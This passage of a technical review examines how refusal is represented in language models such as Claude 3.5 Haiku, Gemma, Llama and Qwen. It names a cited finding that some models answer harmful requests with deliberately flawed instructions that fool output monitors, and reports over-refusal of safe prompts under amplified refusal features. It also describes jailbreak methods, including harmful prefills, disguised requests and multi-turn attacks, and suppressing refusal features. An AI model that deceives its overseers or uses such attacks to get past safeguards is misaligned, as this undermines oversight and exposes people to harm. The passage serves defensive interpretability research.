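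*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) had found comparable heads in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind. At the last token of the prompt, these heads attended to the letter of the correct option and copied it to the output. Their queries and keys seemed to encode an option's place in the list, but this only partly explained what the heads did when the researchers replaced the option labels A to D with random letters.

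Goel and her colleagues call the heads in Haiku "answer selection heads". They considered three ways harm pressure might lead to a wrong answer.

### Does the model still represent the right answer?

To test whether the harmful statement changes which option the model treats as correct, the researchers summed the activation of the "correct answer" feature over each option's tokens. Under harm pressure, the right option's total fell but still exceeded the wrong option's in about 93% of cases. The researchers left the other 7% for future work.

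Haiku thus usually represents the right answer even on questions it gets wrong. The test uses one feature as a proxy for what the model represents as true, and the feature's label could be too narrow or too broad. But Kamath and colleagues had tested such features by weakening them on the right option and adding them to a wrong one, and they regard the results as confirming that Haiku uses these features to choose an answer.

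### Does a late step flip the answer?

Haiku might also select the correct answer as usual and then replace it, for example in the last MLP layer. If so, the answer selection heads should still attend more to the correct option under harm pressure.

The heads often gave the two options similar attention. The wrong option frequently received slightly more, and the heads then carried its letter forward. The disruption therefore happens by the time these heads' attention is computed. A later layer could still add to the effect, but most of the errors can be explained without one.

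### The "refuse and redirect" feature

The remaining explanation was that refusal features disturb the heads' attention. Under harm pressure, the usual pairing of "correct answer" keys with "need an answer" queries still raises the right option's score, but the researchers found a second set of pairs that lowers it. These pairs combine harm-detecting features on the key side with refusal features on the query side.

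The researchers named one refusal feature "refuse and redirect" because, in a broad collection of text, it is active where a model detects harm in a request and offers an alternative. When they steered it negatively, meaning that they reduced its activation, accuracy rose from 48.1% to 93% and attention shifted back towards the right options. They got the same accuracy by changing the feature only where some middle-layer heads compute their queries. This second test is more informative because the change acts only on where those heads attend, whereas reducing the feature everywhere could have restored the answers by another route, such as a later MLP layer.

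The "refuse and redirect" feature pushes an answer selection head away from content that looks harmful, and the right answer loses attention because it looks harmful. The researchers measured the interactions of 1,000 random pairs of features in this head as a baseline for the pairs of interest. The interaction between "refuse and redirect" and harm detection was strongly negative, 3.4 standard deviations below the baseline mean, while its interaction with "correct answer" was negligible.

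Few random feature pairs have an interaction this negative, but a dictionary with millions of features will contain many such pairs by chance. The steering results make a coincidence unlikely here.

This example uses invented numbers to show how the two kinds of pair compete. The head attends only to the two answer options. "Need an answer" has an activation of 1, and so does "refuse and redirect" when the prompt contains a harmful statement. "Correct answer" has an activation of 2 on the right option and 0 on the wrong one. With the harmful statement, harm detection has an activation of 3 on the right option and 0.5 on the wrong one. The interaction is +1 between "need an answer" and "correct answer", and −1 between "refuse and redirect" and harm detection.

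| Condition | Score of right option | Score of wrong option | Attention to right option |
|---|---|---|---|
| No harmful statement | 2 | 0 | 88% |
| Harmful statement | −1 | −0.5 | 38% |
| Harmful statement, "refuse and redirect" set to 0 | 2 | 0 | 88% |
| Harmful statement, harm detection on right option set to 0 | 2 | −0.5 | 92% |
| Harmful statement, harm detection on wrong option raised to 3.5 | −1 | −3.5 | 92% |

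The example also suggests caution about the 93%, because strong negative steering could restore accuracy even if the feature were only part of the normal cause. If steering makes the activation of "refuse and redirect" negative, its product with harm detection changes sign, and the head attends more to the option that looks harmful. At an activation of −1, the right option would receive 99% of the attention, more than it does with no harmful statement.

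### An asymmetry without an explanation

In Haiku, making the wrong option look more harmful worked better than making the right option look less harmful, although according to the last two rows of the table both should work equally well. Accuracy rose to 81% when the researchers increased the harm detection feature on the wrong option, but it did not consistently recover when they reduced the feature on the right option and left "refuse and redirect" alone. The intervention on the wrong option also had to start earlier in the network and cover more layers than the one on "refuse and redirect".

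The researchers offer several possible reasons. One is that the model may spread its assessment of harm over many layers and features before passing it to "refuse and redirect", so that reducing one harm feature leaves the others in place. In the toy example, if six features each contribute 0.5 to the harm activation of 3, removing one raises the right option's score only to −0.5, the same as the wrong option's, and the head splits its attention evenly. Adding harm to the wrong option isn't limited in this way, because researchers can make a single feature as strong as necessary.

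The crosscoder may also be missing part of the mechanism, because its error terms interact with "refuse and redirect" in ways that the researchers have not worked out. The evidence for the refusal side of the interaction will remain stronger than the evidence for the harm side until someone suppresses a whole group of harm features together.

The 81% result suggests that Haiku was not planning to mislead the user, because it gave more correct answers when the wrong ones looked more harmful. Haiku seems more likely to have a general tendency to avoid harmful content, which causes errors when it must choose one of only two options.

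### Withholding as a form of refusal

*Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) sorts refusals into four types. A model can decline directly, decline with an explanation, redirect the user to something related, or comply partially with a deliberately vague or incomplete reply. The texts that activate "refuse and redirect" mostly resemble redirection. Under harm pressure, the same feature leads to a plain "A", which fits none of the four types well because it looks like full compliance, and a measure based on refusal words would miss it.

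Other models withhold answers in more elaborate ways. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) tested more than 80 models and found that some tended to answer harmful requests with dangerous-sounding but deliberately flawed instructions. These replies fooled every output-based monitor in the study, but simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activations detected them reliably. As in Haiku, the activations contained information about the truth that was missing from the reply. But writing convincing false instructions requires far more than a misdirected attention head, so the mechanism in Haiku may not apply to these models.

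Answer selection can also suppress refusal. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reports that heads promoting an answer letter do this in Llama-3.1-8B and, more weakly, in Qwen3-8B.

Goel and her colleagues looked for signs of the same mechanism outside multiple-choice questions by searching for other features that interact negatively with "refuse and redirect" in the answer selection heads. They found one that is active when users list medical symptoms, which Haiku usually declines to diagnose, referring the user to a doctor instead. They saw a similar pattern when a user asked for a fake invoice and the model offered a template for a genuine one. These findings are tentative because they rest on feature interactions and lack the steering tests that support the main result.

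*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) makes it more plausible that the mechanism is general. The researchers examined an answer selection head in Haiku on a broad range of text, and none of the examples that activated it most were multiple-choice questions. The head seemed to copy whatever content the model had marked as relevant and was about to mention, for instance in a sentiment classification task or a dialogue between two speakers. Their best guess is that this is one general behavior, but they checked only a handful of examples. If they are right, a refusal feature that turns such a head away from harmful content could affect many kinds of reply.

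The base model scores 100% with the harmful statements included, so it shows no harm pressure. The effect therefore depends on later training, which may have built the mechanism or only extended an existing one to new situations.

### What a trace with frozen attention would miss

If a researcher traced one of Haiku's wrong answers, "A", through frozen transcoders, the graph would probably run from the tokens of option A to features that promote the letter "A", then to the reply. It would show how the wrong answer reached the reply, but not why the attention heads attended to option A.

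"Refuse and redirect" might not appear in this graph, because it acts by changing attention patterns, and the graph's edges leave out such effects, as Hanna and Ameisen note. The replacement and completeness scores are also computed with the recorded attention held fixed, so a graph could score well on both and still omit the main cause.

Tests that freeze attention patterns also miss a feature's effects on attention. If the researcher suppressed "refuse and redirect" in such a test, the heads would still attend to the wrong option, and the feature would seem unimportant.

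Freezing attention can also make a component look *more* important than it is. In an experiment on repeated names, Kamath and colleagues had to alter the scores of roughly 3–10% of Haiku's heads to change its prediction. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they had to alter fewer than half as many. They suspect that heads in later layers normally compensate when earlier ones stop attending to a token.

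Kamath and colleagues have added attention to attribution graphs by calculating how much each head contributes to an edge and which pairs of features explain the head's attention scores. This is difficult with transcoders because the number of possible routes through attention heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. They therefore use features of the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge spans a single layer. The drawback is that edges through MLP layers are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt being analyzed.

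Their method also cannot automatically pick out the negative interactions that matter, so researchers have to find them by inspection. Harm pressure depends on such an interaction. As of May 2026, Luger and colleagues still had no equivalent of a transcoder for attention layers, and they were studying one pair of positions at a time, which leaves out competition between positions.

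## Refusal features in open Gemma models

Unlike Claude 3.5 Haiku, Google's Gemma models can be downloaded by anyone, along with transcoders trained for them. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) used such transcoders to study refusal features in Gemma 2. Their paper, *Any-Depth Alignment*, is mainly about a defence that stops a model in the middle of a harmful reply, and the features offer a partial explanation of why it works.

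### Why models fail to stop

Safety training mostly affects the start of a reply, so if a reply to a harmful request begins by complying, the model tends to continue it. Attackers can exploit this where an interface lets them write the start of the reply, known as a prefill. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, a harmful prefill of 25 tokens cut refusal rates from nearly 100% to below 10%, even in recent open models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss. Claude Sonnet 4 kept refusing with longer prefills, but at 100 tokens it refused less than a quarter of the time.

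As a remedy, Qi and colleagues had proposed training models on harmful replies that break off into a refusal. The break comes within the first hundred tokens, and the protection fades beyond that depth. A version of Gemma 2 9B trained this way refused about half the time after a harmful prefill of 500 tokens. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to conflicting training goals, since following instructions requires smooth continuations while the remedy requires abrupt breaks.

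### Repeating the assistant header

The assistant header is the group of template markers between the user's message and the reply. In Gemma, it closes the user's turn, opens a new one and labels the next speaker "model". It normally appears once per reply. The defence inserts it again partway through the reply, so the text looks as if a new reply is about to begin just below the harmful text.

In the "rethinking" version of the defence, which requires no training, software copies the conversation at regular intervals, adds the header to the copy, and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens there. If those tokens contain a refusal, the software ends the original reply and shows the refusal. Otherwise, it discards the copy and lets the original reply continue.

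The probe version generates no text. It reads the activation vector $h$ at one token of the inserted header, usually the speaker's name, and estimates the probability that the reply is harmful:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}.$$

Zhang and colleagues fitted $w$ and $b$ for each model on about 22,000 harmless and 11,000 harmful replies, which they sampled every 25 tokens. On held-out replies, the probes were more than 99.5% accurate. Probes that read the last ordinary token of the reply were consistently worse.

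The signal at the header also became clearer as the reply lengthened. In Llama-3.1-8B, activations for harmful and harmless conversations overlapped immediately after the prompt but separated later in the reply. A second check can therefore detect harm that the first missed, because the model now processes its own harmful text as well as the request.

### How well the defence works

The table below gives the results for Gemma 2 9B. The first column of numbers shows how often each defence stopped a harmful reply after a prefill of 500 tokens, as a range over four sets of harmful requests. The other two columns show how often adversarial prompts succeeded, averaged over four kinds of attack. Granite Guardian is a separate safety classifier from IBM.

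| Defence | Stopped after 500 tokens | Attacks that succeeded, AdvBench | Attacks that succeeded, JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0–1.3% | 76.5% | 73.8% |
| Training on mid-reply refusals | 47.0–61.3% | 62.5% | 61.3% |
| Granite Guardian | 95.6–99.6% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Repeated header, rethinking | 79.2–93.6% | 19.5% | 20.5% |
| Repeated header, probe | 99.7–100% | 2.0% | 3.5% |

According to the paper's abstract, the defence reduces the average success rate of adversarial prompts to below 3%. This holds for the probe on Gemma 2 9B with AdvBench, but not for every model and test. On JailbreakBench, the average success rate with the probe was between 3.5% and 8.0% for the five models tested, and Granite Guardian did better on all five. The probe's main advantage is speed. It adds about 25 milliseconds per check regardless of the reply's length, whereas a separate classifier needs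 almost half a second for a reply of 10,000 tokens.

The two versions of the defence also measure different things. With the probe, a "refusal" means a classifier detected harm and software stopped the reply. Only the rethinking version tests whether the model itself will refuse. In Mistral's Ministral 8B, the probe caught 95% of the adversarial attacks on JailbreakBench, but the model refused only 44%. The model evidently represented the harm in many cases without refusing, much as Haiku's danger features stayed active after researchers suppressed its refusal to write the cleaning advertisement.

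The probe may have learned to detect one model's style as well as harm, because its harmful training examples all came from a GPT model that the researchers had deliberately misaligned. The prefills in the main test came from the same model. The adversarial prompts are a better test because the target models wrote the harmful replies themselves, and the probe still caught most of them. The probe was less reliable after the researchers fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B on harmless instructions. It still stopped more than 99% of harmful replies after a 100-token prefill, but one kind of adversarial prompt got past it up to half the time.

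Zhang and colleagues could see only Claude Sonnet 4's replies, not its activations, so they could use only the rethinking version. They added an extra assistant turn after the harmful prefill, which inserts the header indirectly. This raised the refusal rate from at most about 15% after long prefills to at least 90%. The header's effect on replies is therefore not limited to small open models.

### Seven features on one prompt

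Zhang and colleagues used transcoders with *circuit-tracer* to see what happens inside Gemma 2 when the header is reinserted. They picked seven features that they associate with refusal, one in each layer from 18 to 24, and recorded each one's activation at every token of one harmful conversation. The features were almost inactive throughout the harmful reply. When they inserted the header, the features became active again, most strongly on the word "model" and the line break after it. This matches the main experiments, where the model switches to a refusal at that point.

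The result suggests that these features are tied to the place where a reply starts, which also proved important in the studies of Haiku and Llama-2. If the features simply detected harmful words, they should have been active throughout the reply.

It may also explain why a model doesn't stop once it has started a harmful reply. The attention heads can attend to the harmful text at every token, but if the features that promote refusal are active mainly at the header, they contribute little after the reply has begun.

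One prompt can't establish this, however. The features might respond to the start of any new assistant turn, whether or not the conversation is harmful. Distinguishing the two explanations requires a harmless reply with the same header inserted:

| | Harmful reply | Harmless reply |
|---|---|---|
| No header inserted | Almost silent (observed) | Silent under both explanations |
| Header inserted | Active (observed) | Silent if the features track refusal, active if they track a new turn |

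Zhang and colleagues show only the harmful reply. In their behavioral tests, the rethinking version rarely interrupted harmless replies from Gemma 2 9B. It did so in at most 0.6% of cases on seven ordinary test sets and in 6.2% on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts with alarming words. The header alone therefore doesn't make the model refuse. But these results don't establish that the seven features depend on harm, because other features might supply that information.

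Zhang and colleagues describe the seven features as having a high impact but don't explain how they selected them. If they chose features that were active at the header when the model refused, that choice partly explains the peak there. The features' inactivity elsewhere would still be informative, but only about these seven.

The transcoders were also trained on the base version of Gemma 2, while the conversation ran on the instruction-tuned version. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch but argue that the pattern is still clear. However, Kissane and colleagues found that SAEs trained without chats represent refusal poorly, so a feature from transcoders trained this way may have a broader meaning than "refusal". The model's size is also uncertain, but the features probably come from a smaller model than the one in the table of results, because *circuit-tracer* lists Gemma 2 transcoders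 only for the model with 2 billion parameters.

Most importantly, nobody tested the features' effect on refusal by changing their activations. If the features cause the refusal, suppressing them at the inserted header should weaken the refusal, and activating them in the middle of a harmful reply should help stop the reply. Without such a test, the features are only known to correlate with refusal. The published plot shows activations at each token but no edges between features, so it also does not show how attention heads carry information from the harmful reply to the header.

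### Why an active feature may have little influence

*CRaFT* (Kim, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found that in Gemma 3 1B, the features with the most traced influence on the reply affected refusal more than the most active features did.

The difference is easiest to see with a feature that tracks a prompt's topic. Suppose one user asks how to make a poisonous gas and another asks for help with chemistry homework. The numbers below are invented, and each contribution is the activation times the weight, as for any edge of an attribution graph.

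| Feature | Activation, poison request | Activation, homework | Weight on refusal | Contribution, poison request | Contribution, homework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry topic | 10 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Harmful request | 2 | 0 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 0 |

On the poison request, the "chemistry topic" feature is five times as active as the "harmful request" feature but contributes a thirtieth as much to refusal. This is unsurprising, because the model needs to represent the topic to write anything about chemistry.

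Researchers can filter out topic features by ranking features by their difference in activation between harmful and harmless prompts, provided both sets cover the same topics. If the harmless prompts are all about cooking, the "chemistry topic" feature differs by 10 between the two sets and the "harmful request" feature by 2, so the topic feature still ranks first.

A topic feature can still matter indirectly, as "weapon topic" did in the earlier toy graph by contributing to "harmful request". Influence over all paths includes these indirect effects, so it is a better guide to how much a feature matters than activation or direct contribution alone.

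Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured a similar split in Gemma 2, but with SAE features and ordinary topics instead of refusal. They gave each feature two scores. The input score is high if the words that activate the feature are also the words its writing vector promotes. The output score is high if amplifying the feature makes the model more likely to write those words. They sampled 100 features from every layer of the 2B and 9B models, and few scored high on both.

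One feature was active on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 but an output score of almost zero. Amplifying it moderately had no visible effect, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat the word "school". Another feature, which promoted words for hair, had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Amplifying it produced a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair. The texts that activate a feature can therefore be a poor guide to how the feature affects the model's output.

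Features in the first half of the network mostly had high input scores, and those in the last third mostly had high output scores. In between, both scores were low. A general "harmful request" feature might well be in this middle group, because it would affect the reply through later features rather than by directly promoting particular words. If so, selecting features with high input or output scores would miss it.

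This pattern also suggests another reading of the seven features in Gemma 2. Layers 18 to 24 are near the end of the 26-layer 2B model, so if the features come from that model, they may mainly promote the words of a refusal. They would then be inactive in the middle of a harmful reply because the model wasn't about to write those words. Their inactivity would result from the model's failure to refuse, and the cause of that failure would lie earlier in the network.

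A causal claim requires an intervention, as *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) notes, so high influence alone doesn't prove a causal role.

### What outside researchers can check

Anyone who doubts the result for the seven Gemma features can check it by adding the missing harmless reply, trying hundreds of other conversations, or suppressing the features. Readers of the Claude studies can't trace new prompts themselves.

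Researchers can also check whether findings from Claude hold in another model. *circuit-tracer* did this in Gemma 2 2B with a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model's graph contained an intermediate step for Texas, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's did. Weakening the Texas features and strengthening those for California changed the most likely answer from Austin to Sacramento. *circuit-tracer* noted in November 2025 that nobody had studied refusal systematically with such circuits.

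Since Zhang and colleagues' experiment, Google DeepMind (2025) has released Gemma Scope 2, which includes transcoders for the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models and lists refusal mechanisms among its intended uses. Researchers could therefore repeat the header experiment without the mismatch between model and transcoder. They could also trace the same refusal with dictionaries of different sizes to see whether the features at the header still appear.

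Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* reports that the release includes crosscoders for every model size, each covering four layers. Goel and her colleagues used a crosscoder to show that a refusal feature in Haiku redirects attention heads. The Gemma crosscoders cover too few layers to repeat that study in full, but they would allow a first test of whether refusal features also act on attention in an open model.

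## What sparse autoencoders show about refusal

Most studies of refusal features use sparse autoencoders (SAEs), not transcoders. Public SAEs exist for several Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, and researchers can test what a feature does to refusal without tracing a whole circuit. The results help answer whether the many detectors of specific harms all feed a single switch, which the Haiku studies left open.

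### What an SAE captures and what it leaves out

An SAE trained on the residual stream reconstructs the whole stream, including the output of attention heads, whereas MLP transcoders cover only what the MLP layers add. If an attention head copies information about a harmful word to the template markers after the request, the SAE can have a feature for that information there, but transcoders capture it only if a later MLP layer responds to it. This difference matters for refusal because attention heads accounted for most of the patching effect in Llama-2.

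Unlike a transcoder, an SAE doesn't provide direct connections between features. Researchers have to change an early feature and see how a later one responds, or estimate the response from a gradient. Both methods give the total effect over all routes, including those through attention patterns, but don't show the intermediate steps.

### Harm features that drive refusal features

*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* used this approach on the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each harmful request, the researchers shortlisted features whose writing vectors resembled the refusal direction, then kept the few with the largest estimated effect on whether the reply began with "I" or with the first word of a compliant answer.

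They tested the selected features on 100 requests from each of three collections (JailbreakBench, HarmBench and AdvBench), using a classifier to check whether suppressing the features led to harmful replies. The two-step rule found effective features in both models. Selecting features only by their resemblance to the refusal direction worked in Llama but not in Gemma. Selecting them only by their estimated effect on the first word mostly failed, probably because a refusal involves more than one word. The researchers selected and tested the features on the same requests, so the results show that the features matter for those requests but don't establish that they would work on new ones.

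The researchers then looked for features that recur across seven categories of harmful request. Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared in every category. They called these refusal features and treated the rest as harm features. Suppressing the refusal features weakened refusal far more than suppressing the harm features, even when the harm features came from the same category as the request.

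To test whether harm features drive refusal features, researchers suppressed the harm features and measured the refusal features at the template markers after the request. As a control, they repeated the test, suppressing 100 times as many randomly chosen features instead.

| | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in refusal features, harm features suppressed | 48% | 51% |
| Fall in refusal features, random features suppressed | 5% | 19% |
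| Drop in probability of "I", harm features suppressed | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| Drop in probability of "I", random features suppressed | 0.06 | 0.04 |

This is causal evidence for something like the funnel that Lindsey and colleagues inferred in Haiku, mainly from weights and influence scores. At least in these two models, detectors of specific harms strengthen a smaller, general group of refusal features. The size of the effect is less certain, because the researchers pushed the harm features below zero instead of setting them to zero. They also defined the two groups by how widely each feature recurs, not by its meaning, so a rare feature that directly promotes refusal would count as a harm feature.

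### What changes when a disguise works

The same study examined harmful requests from WildJailbreak, a synthetic dataset, that had been reworded to look harmless. Each model failed to refuse about 70% of them. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the requests in plain terms, then measured how much less active the features were on the disguised version than on the plain one. They kept only pairs whose plain version the model refused (38% of the rewritten requests for Gemma and 42% for Llama).

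| Fall in activation compared with the plain request | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal features, disguise worked | 73% | 40% |
| Refusal features, disguise failed | 18% | 10% |
| Harm features, disguise worked | 49% | 10% |
| Harm features, disguise failed | 30% | 5% |

The fall in refusal features is unsurprising, since the researchers compared requests that the model answered with versions it refused. The harm features are more informative. In Llama, they fell by only 10% when the disguise worked, so the model apparently still represented most of the harm but didn't refuse. In Gemma, the disguise also weakened the harm features considerably, so a defence that monitors these features might catch more of these requests in Llama than in Gemma.

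*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* also reports that refusal features improve classification of unfamiliar adversarial prompts. The researchers used only plain requests to train two classifiers, one on the refusal features and one on the full activations. On disguised requests that the model had failed to refuse, the feature classifier scored 85% in Gemma and 66% in Llama, while the activation classifier scored 52% and 3%.

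For these scores, the researchers counted "harmless" as the *correct* label for a disguised request, because they wanted to know whether the classifier could detect that the model wasn't refusing. The classifier trained on Llama's full activations scored 3% because it labelled 97% of the disguised requests harmful, which is what a safety filter should do. The refusal features are therefore better for predicting whether the model will refuse, but worse for judging whether it should.

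### One direction or several?

Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction controls refusal of harmful requests. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* tests whether this extends to other reasons for refusing. The study covers 11 sets of prompts, including harmful requests, requests for professional advice, questions too vague to answer, tasks the model cannot perform, and harmless requests that models wrongly refuse. The researchers computed a refusal direction for each set in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B.

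In Gemma, the refusal directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 with one another, and some pairs were almost perpendicular. They formed two clusters, one for safety and content policy and another for missing information or abilities. This is good evidence that no single direction represents every refusal.

However, adding any of the directions had much the same effect on behaviour. In Gemma, it raised the refusal rate to 92–100% on prompts that warranted refusal and 93–100% on harmless ones. The directions differed mainly in how they made the model refuse. A direction from questions that treat the model as a person made it stress that it isn't human, while one from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion.

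The similar refusal rates are weaker evidence for a shared mechanism than they seem, because the rates for different directions can't differ much once a model refuses nearly everything. The researchers saw the same general trade-off at lower strengths, but directions for vague or impossible requests took effect more gradually. In Qwen, the direction for incomplete requests produced a refusal rate of only 50% at the reported strength, while most of the others exceeded 90%.

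On a mixed set of prompts, most of the 11 directions affected only a small share of refusals when removed individually. In Gemma, removing any one of them turned at most 14.1% of the refusals into answers. Removing a direction computed from all 11 sets together did so for 81.1% in Gemma, 69.5% in Llama and 87.1% in Qwen. One direction can thus account for much of the refusal behaviour, but researchers may miss it if they use only one kind of refusal to look for it.

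The effect of the individual directions remains unclear. The paper also reports that removing the safety direction made safety refusals fall sharply, while 30% to 50% of refusals for other reasons remained. This is hard to reconcile with the result on the mixed set, where removing the same direction turned only 1.8% of Gemma's refusals into answers. The combined direction's advantage is safer to rely on because it is large in all three models.

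### A shared core with specialised features

To explain why different directions have similar effects, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* breaks them down into SAE features in Gemma and Llama. The researchers ranked the features by a separation score. For each feature, they subtracted the share of answered harmless prompts on which it was active from the share of refused prompts on which it was active:

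$$\Delta_j = f_j(\text{refused}) - f_j(\text{answered}).$$

A feature active on 90% of the refused prompts and 20% of the answered ones scores 0.7. The score is based on activity at the token just before the reply and excludes prompts that the model wrongly refused or wrongly answered. It measures how often a feature is active, not how strongly, and a high score doesn't show that the feature causes refusal.

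A small core of high-scoring features appeared across the 11 sets, while many specialised features appeared in only one or a few. The core features responded to things such as harmful requests, illicit content and disinformation. The specialised features included ones for harassment and for requests involving formats the model can't handle. The top-ranked features reproduced the original directions well, with average cosine similarities between 0.85 and 0.97. The directions therefore seem to be different mixtures of overlapping sets of features, which would explain how they can point different ways and still have a common effect.

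The researchers tested this by averaging the writing vectors of the ten highest-scoring features for each set and adding the result to the model's activations. Refusals rose far more than they did with random features, though some results in Llama were odd. Adding the average for requests about crime made Llama refuse 98% of harmless prompts but only 59% of prompts that warranted refusal. It had refused half of each group beforehand, so the intervention mostly added refusals of harmless prompts. Averaging ten vectors also can't show which of the ten features matter.

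Redundancy also makes refusal features hard to count. Prakash and colleagues (2026), as summarised in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, found redundant refusal features that stay inactive until earlier ones are suppressed, so the features active in an ordinary refusal are probably only some of those that can take part.

These studies suggest that models have separate representations for specific harms, which feed a common group of refusal features. They also suggest that a single direction can capture enough of that group's effect to switch most refusals on or off.

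### A feature that writes the opening word

Some features near the end of the process that produces a refusal may do little more than start the refusal sentence. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, found one such feature in Qwen3-1.7B. The refusals in that study concern missing knowledge rather than harm, and Kazei did not test whether the two kinds share a direction in this model.

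Kazei asked the model 784 factual questions. It answered 235 correctly and 402 wrongly, and declined 147, all of which concerned events after its training data ended. Nearly all the refusals began with a phrase such as "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023". A classifier trained on the activations just before the reply was 7.4 percentage points more accurate at distinguishing upcoming refusals from wrong answers than classifiers that saw only the question.

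To find the features behind this difference, Kazei ranked an SAE's 32,768 features in three ways. Two rankings measured how closely a feature matched the classifier's direction, and the third compared the feature's activation on refusals and wrong answers. Only one feature was in the top eight of all three rankings, and it promotes the word "as" in several spellings and languages. It was active on every refusal but also on 49% of the wrong answers.

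Kazei then added this feature's writing vector to the activations on 30 questions that the model had answered wrongly. When the added vector was large enough, all 30 replies began with a refusal phrase. Adding an apology feature, which was active on 97% of refusals, never made the model open with an apology. Of the features tested, only the one for "as" had the expected effect on the opening word, but Kazei didn't test every feature associated with refusal.

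About a third of these openings led to full refusals, whether they came from pushing along the classifier's direction, adding the single feature or forcing the model to start with the refusal phrase. In the rest, the model went on to answer, as in "As of 2024..." followed by a claim. The feature therefore seems to affect the reply only by determining its first word, after which the model continues as it would from any text. Thirty questions are too few to rule out modest differences between the three methods.

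Pushing in the opposite direction turned most refusals into wrong answers and left almost all of the originally correct answers intact. The model had therefore been refusing to guess, rather than withholding correct answers it could have given.

Haiku seems to decline factual questions by default, and features for familiar names suppress this. Kazei found the reverse in Qwen, which seems to attempt an answer by default and refuse when a question about recent events triggers the refusal. Llama 3.2 3B behaved more like Haiku, refusing 97.5% of the questions about recent events that it did not answer correctly. Findings about the "I don't know" circuit in one model may therefore not apply to another.

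The study also weakens one argument for multiple refusal mechanisms. The writing vector of the "as" feature and the classifier's direction were 81 degrees apart, almost perpendicular, but both made the model begin its response with the same words. Different directions can have the same effect on the next word, so we can't tell from the angle between two directions whether they belong to different circuits.

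Kazei notes that the direction shows where the model writes its decision to refuse, not how it computes that decision. Tracing a refusal back from its first word carries the same risk, because the most influential feature in the graph may only make the model output that word.

### The cost of strengthening refusal

If a feature causes refusal, amplifying it should make a model safer. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) tested this on Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*. They started from one refusal to give instructions for making a petrol bomb and found fewer than 100 features that were active on at least two of its tokens. They amplified these features on 250 prompts from WildGuard, a set of safe and unsafe requests, and chose the feature with the strongest and most consistent effect on refusals.

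The experiments compared two strengths of amplification with a system prompt that told the model to consider safety before replying. MMLU tests general knowledge with multiple-choice questions, and GSM8K consists of arithmetic word problems.

| | Unchanged | Moderate | Strong | System prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe WildGuard prompts refused | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% | 69.5% |
| Multi-turn attacks that succeeded | 55.9% | 42.7% | 32.6% | 29.4% |
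| Safe WildGuard prompts refused | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% | 18.1% |
| MMLU accuracy | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% | 68.0% |
| GSM8K accuracy | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% | 83.5% |

Amplifying a feature found in one refusal about one weapon therefore made the model more robust across many kinds of harm, which is further evidence for a shared core. But the model also refused many more safe prompts, and strong amplification cut its arithmetic score by more than half. The system prompt did slightly better against multi-turn attacks and barely lowered the benchmark scores. It did worse on XSTest, the set of harmless prompts with alarming words, where it raised refusals from 21.6% to 55.2%, while strong amplification raised them to 45.6%.

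O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals in the benchmark replies, so refusals did not cause the lower scores. On MMLU, the amplified model chose option C far more often than the other options. Scores fell in every broad subject area, including mathematics, where nothing should prompt a refusal.

Forcing a feature to be strongly active on every token may disrupt the model's computation whatever the feature represents, which would explain why benchmark scores fell when O'Brien and colleagues amplified a refusal feature. When they amplified a feature for Western philosophy as a control, scores fell even further in some cases. The model also began to invent facts, such as that Alan Turing created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. One control feature can't prove this explanation, but it makes the losses poor evidence that refusal features are entangled with general abilities, as the abstract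 suggests they may be.

A smaller test on Llama 3.1 8B produced a similar result to the one on Phi-3 Mini. Amplifying a refusal feature raised refusals of unsafe WildGuard prompts from 59.8% to 80.0%, but it also raised refusals of safe ones from 3.1% to 11.9% and lowered the MMLU score from 68.0% to 59.1%.

Ding, Xu and colleagues (2026) show in *REINS* that developers can avoid much of the downside by intervening only on risky prompts. Their method adds refusal features and suppresses features that support the harmful reply the model has begun to write. They tested it mainly on Qwen3.5-4B-Base, with 900 harmful requests set in plausible contexts, such as a fundraising campaign for a film.

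| | Harmful replies | Refusals | MMLU-Pro accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 90.3% | 3.7% | 50.0% |
| Refusal feature amplified, after O'Brien and colleagues | 65.0% | 2.3% | 48.0% |
| Both interventions, every prompt | 26.3% | 63.7% | 45.4% |
| Both interventions, risky prompts only | 26.7% | 62.7% | 49.9% |

Amplifying refusal features alone reduced harmful replies but produced almost no refusals, and the output became degenerate in 19% of cases. Harmful replies can therefore become rarer simply because the model stops working properly, so coherent refusals need to be counted separately when scoring safety.

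The two parts of the combined method also had different effects. Suppressing support for the harmful reply mostly led to safe replies that weren't refusals, while adding refusal features increased refusals but left many replies harmful. This fits the distinction between harm and refusal, although Ding and colleagues identified the features from the text of replies rather than from the model's assessment of the request.

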